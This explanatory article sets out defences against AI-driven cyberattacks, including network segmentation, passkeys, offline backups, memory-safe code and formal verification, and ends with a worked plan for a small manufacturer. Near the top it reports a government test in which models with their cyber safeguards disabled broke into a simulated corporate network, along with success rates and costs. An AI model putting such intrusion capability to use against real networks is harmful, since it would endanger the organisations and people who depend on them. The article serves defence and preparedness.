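In autumn 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested how much an AI attacker can do once it can move around a network. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which followed many recommended defences and had no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did when the institute turned off their cyber safeguards.

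| Model | Result | Median cost of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | $168 |

The fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which suggests that good design alone may not keep such a model out. But the network had no security team to notice the attack or respond to it, and it was smaller than most company networks. A set-up mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended.

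*Dividing the network* makes each step of such an attack harder. On an undivided network, an intruder who takes over a receptionist's computer can try to connect to the payroll server, the design files and the factory machines. On a divided one, that computer can connect only to the systems a receptionist uses. The intruder has to find another flaw or steal another login to get further, and each attempt gives the company a chance to notice.

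Oracle's Zero Trust Packet Routing applies this idea to its cloud. An administrator writes rules in readable language about which systems may communicate and which routes may lead to sensitive data. A rule might allow the online shop to send orders to the order database and forbid everything else. Both these rules and the ordinary network controls must allow a connection, so an error in one doesn't necessarily expose the database. As Smith points out, a hijacked AI agent can't talk its way past a rule enforced at the network level.

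The rules don't stop an attack through a permitted connection. If the shop is allowed to read every customer's address from the database, an intruder who controls the shop can read them too. The company also has to update the rules when it buys a new system, and a hurried administrator may allow too many connections.

*Stronger identity checks* protect against stolen passwords, which played a part in many of the year's break-ins. A passkey replaces the password with a secret stored on the user's phone, computer or security key. It works only with the genuine website, so an employee can't type it into a fake one. The older method of asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app, also helps a great deal. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues, 2023) examined Microsoft customers' accounts and found that it cut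 the risk of a takeover by about 98.6% even when the password had leaked.

Some attackers steal the token that keeps a person logged in, as a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate did in 2026. Making people log in again before they do something sensitive makes a stolen token less useful. Oracle sells a check of this kind, OCI Identity Assurance, which can use biometrics to confirm who is approving a payment or a change of permissions. It can't show that the person read what they were approving.

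*Tested backups* limit the damage when other defenses fail. An intruder may be able to destroy a backup that shares a network and administrator password with the original, so at least one copy needs to be out of reach. The security company Sophos surveyed ransomware victims in 2024 and found a median recovery cost of $3 million where attackers had damaged the backups, compared with $375,000 where they had not. The damaged backups probably don't explain the whole difference, since attackers who reach backups have usually got further into other systems too. In its 2025 survey, Sophos found an average recovery cost of $1.53 million, excluding any ransom.

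Backups can't undo a leak. If a thief copies the customer list and threatens to publish it, restoring the company's own copy doesn't help.

Two CISA exercises, in which teams attacked organisations with their permission, show the difference that people and procedures make. According to Nick Tausek of the security company Swimlane, quoted by TechFinitive, one organisation caught the intrusion early and contained it. The other also had security controls, but it had not tuned its alarms well and its teams did not work together closely, so the attackers could move much more freely.

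### Preventing whole classes of flaw

Many of the worst flaws in this story, including the one Mythos found in FFmpeg, are errors in handling memory. Programmers who use the older languages C and C++ have to prevent these errors themselves. *Memory-safe* languages such as Rust, Java and Python prevent most of them automatically. If a Rust program tries to write to the eleventh place in a list of ten, it normally stops with an error instead of overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

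Google has some of the best evidence that this works. Jeff Vander Stoep, who works on Android security, reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20%. He estimated about 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is imprecise because it rests on a single flaw in about five million lines, and people have had longer to search the older code. But even if the Rust rate were ten times higher, it would still be about 500 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

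The switch also seems to have saved Google time. Its programmers had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them. Google got these results mainly by writing new code in Rust, without rewriting all of its old code. This approach is cheap for a company that is still developing its product, but it does little for a program that nobody has changed in 15 years.

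AI may make rewriting such programs affordable. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that a team of 16 AI agents had written a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, in about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler cost about $20,000 to write and could build the Linux kernel. At about 20 cents a line, cost would no longer be the main obstacle to replacing many old business programs.

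A compiler is an unusually good case, though, because large collections of tests already define what it should do. An old stock-control program may have no tests at all. It may also contain rules that someone added for one customer in 2009 and that nobody remembers, though the customer still relies on them. Finding out what the old program does could cost more than writing the new one.

Memory safety does not prevent other kinds of flaws. A payroll system written in Rust can still show an employee a colleague's salary if the programmer forgot to check who was asking. Rust also lets programmers turn off some of its checks in marked sections, which they sometimes need to do to control hardware.

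When nobody can rewrite the code, hardware can contain some of the damage. CHERI, a processor design, limits which memory each reference in a program can reach, and the processor blocks any access outside those limits. Programs in C and C++ can benefit with relatively small changes, but the companies running them need new chips.

*Formal verification* goes further than any programming language. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code always does it. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases someone tries, a proof covers every case the specification describes. If the specification requires that no input make the program write outside its own memory, a valid proof rules out the kind of flaw that let a file with 65,536 slices break FFmpeg.

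The classic example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof that about 8,700 lines of C matched their specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including developing tools and methods. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, so people have mostly kept such proofs for small, critical components.

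AI could change this calculation because a model can write the proof and a small, trusted program can check it. Nobody has to trust the model, since the checker rejects a bad proof however convincing it looks. People still have to get the specification right. If it omits the rule that employees may not see one another's salaries, a program can leak them all and still match the specification. The proof also holds only if the hardware works as described, and Altman expects models to find flaws in hardware too.

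### What government agencies advised in 2026

Cybersecurity agencies were giving advice about AI-found flaws well before Altman spoke in Las Vegas. In May, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to expect a rush of updates fixing decades of neglected problems. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) calls these problems "technical debt" and blames people who put short-term gains ahead of building resilient products. Magouyrk's description of flaws built up over 50 years is similar but assigns less blame.

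The NCSC advised updating devices at the edge of the network first and then working inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Singapore's cybersecurity agency also put internet-facing systems first in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*. CISA has a further reason for this order, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*. Intruders already inside a network tend to use its own tools and accounts and seldom need another software flaw. Patching inner systems does little to stop this, but dividing the network and requiring strong identity checks does more.

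The NCSC agrees with Altman that patching isn't enough. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, explained in Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* why patching faster has limits. He wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and design their networks better. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency also asked software makers to adopt memory safety and containment technologies such as CHERI.

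The agencies disagree with Altman, or at least differ in emphasis, about whether companies need something new. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA said on 30 November that AI attack tools don't change the protections companies need but make them more urgent. The agency had already responded to numerous incidents involving such tools in federal, state and local government and in critical infrastructure. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) makes much the same point in its title. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) said in June that effective security controls remained the best defence.

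The agencies are also less eager than Altman to see companies buy more AI. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the NCSC warned organisations not to rush into using models to find flaws without first considering the risks and whether they have the staff to handle the results. Finding more flaws does little for a company that already has hundreds it has not patched.

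By December, the NCSC sounded more alarmed. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) followed the Zero Energy results and addressed all organisations. KBY Technologies reports that the agency now wanted internet-facing systems patched "within hours (rather than days)" and thought any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was likely to be out of date. The NCSC said it was possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some UK company networks. It expected freely downloadable models to reach a similar level during 2027.

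Zero Energy casts doubt on whether familiar measures are enough, because the simulated company had adopted many of them and still lost every time to the two strongest models. But the NCSC said such attacks would probably be detectable, and the simulation had nobody watching for them. Familiar measures may therefore still work if they slow the attacker down and someone responds in time. In line with this, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency recently urged tighter access controls and "advance authorization", which would matter most when an attack takes hours and the manager who could approve a shutdown is asleep.

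Much of this advice is old, and companies that ignored it for years mostly did so because following it took money and time. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment.

### A manufacturer with two security staff

A hypothetical company of 300 people makes metal fittings. Its cutting machines depend on computers whose operating system no longer gets patches. Its stock program is 15 years old but still gets occasional updates from the program's supplier. Every computer is on one network. Employees connect from home through a remote-access device, and the firm that services the cutting machines has its own permanent connection. Two people look after security.

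Companies can begin by listing everything that outsiders can reach from the internet and disconnecting whatever doesn't need to be there. The servicing firm's connection can stay off until an engineer needs it. This step comes first because it takes only days, costs almost nothing and protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, since outsiders can't directly attack a system they can't reach.

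*Passkeys* come next, starting with the two administrators, remote access and email. Intruders often get in with stolen passwords. Email comes early because an intruder who can read it can often reset the passwords to other systems. Most employees can use passkeys on a phone or laptop they already have.

The third job is to make backups, including of the cutting machines' settings. Companies easily forget these because they don't think of a machine as a computer. One copy should be offline. The staff should then restore the stock program onto a spare computer and time how long that takes. In November, a trade group for infrastructure operators also told chief executives to test their recovery (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*).

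Preparing for recovery can reduce expected losses more than dividing the network, even though a divided network could prevent the disaster. Suppose there is roughly an 8% chance each year that an attack stops the factory, that recovery takes 15 days, and that each day costs $100,000. The expected loss is $120,000 a year. Tested backups that cut recovery to three days would reduce it to $24,000, while a divided network that cut the chance of a stoppage to 2% would reduce it to $30,000.

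| Measures in place | Chance per year | Days lost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8% | 15 | $120,000 |
| Divided network | 2% | 15 | $30,000 |
| Tested backups | 8% | 3 | $24,000 |
| Both | 2% | 3 | $6,000 |

With these invented numbers, the two measures help about equally, but the company could have working backups within weeks, while dividing the network might take months. Once the backups work, dividing the network would save a further $18,000 a year, so the company shouldn't spend ten times that on an elaborate version of it. The answer would change if the company's main worry were the theft of customers' designs, since backups don't prevent theft.

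*Patching* needs a routine that two people can keep up. Between them they work about 80 hours of a 168-hour week, often at the same time, so they can't always install a patch themselves within hours. The remote-access device and the office computers should update automatically. For the rest, the staff can use CISA's four questions and leave most flaws until the next planned maintenance. The NCSC also favours updating by default but makes an exception for safety-critical systems, which could include a cutting machine because it could injure someone if it started unexpectedly.

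The company can then divide the network, beginning with the cutting machines, because no patch is coming for them. It might let them receive job files from one office computer and block all other connections. AI makes this more urgent. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports newly discovered flaws in the software built into connected devices, a category that includes the kind of equipment factories keep for decades. The staff should make the change during a planned shutdown, in case the machines rely on a connection that nobody knew about.

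Someone also has to *watch for intruders at night*. The company could pay an outside monitoring firm and give it written permission to disconnect the office network without calling anyone. A false alarm might lose the company a morning's work, but waiting until 8 a.m. could give an attacker as quick as the one in Zero Energy enough time to finish.

Suppliers can do much of the remaining work. A cloud provider can patch the email and payroll systems, as Oracle does automatically for the services it manages. Memory-safe code, AI-assisted rewriting and mathematical proof are also jobs for software makers, but the manufacturer can ask about them when it next buys something, and ask how many years of patches the price includes. The stock program is the best candidate for replacement, perhaps with a service that its supplier hosts and updates.

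Only the company can decide which machines the factory can run without for a day, or whether an old connection is still needed. Its contracts with suppliers may leave some of the patching to the company, so before an attack happens, the two staff should check who is responsible for patching each system.

An AI service that searches for flaws belongs near the end of the list. The company wrote almost none of its own software, so it would have to pass most of the findings to suppliers and wait for fixes. A penetration test would be more useful once the network is divided. The tester could check whether the new barriers work by trying to reach the cutting machines from an ordinary office computer.
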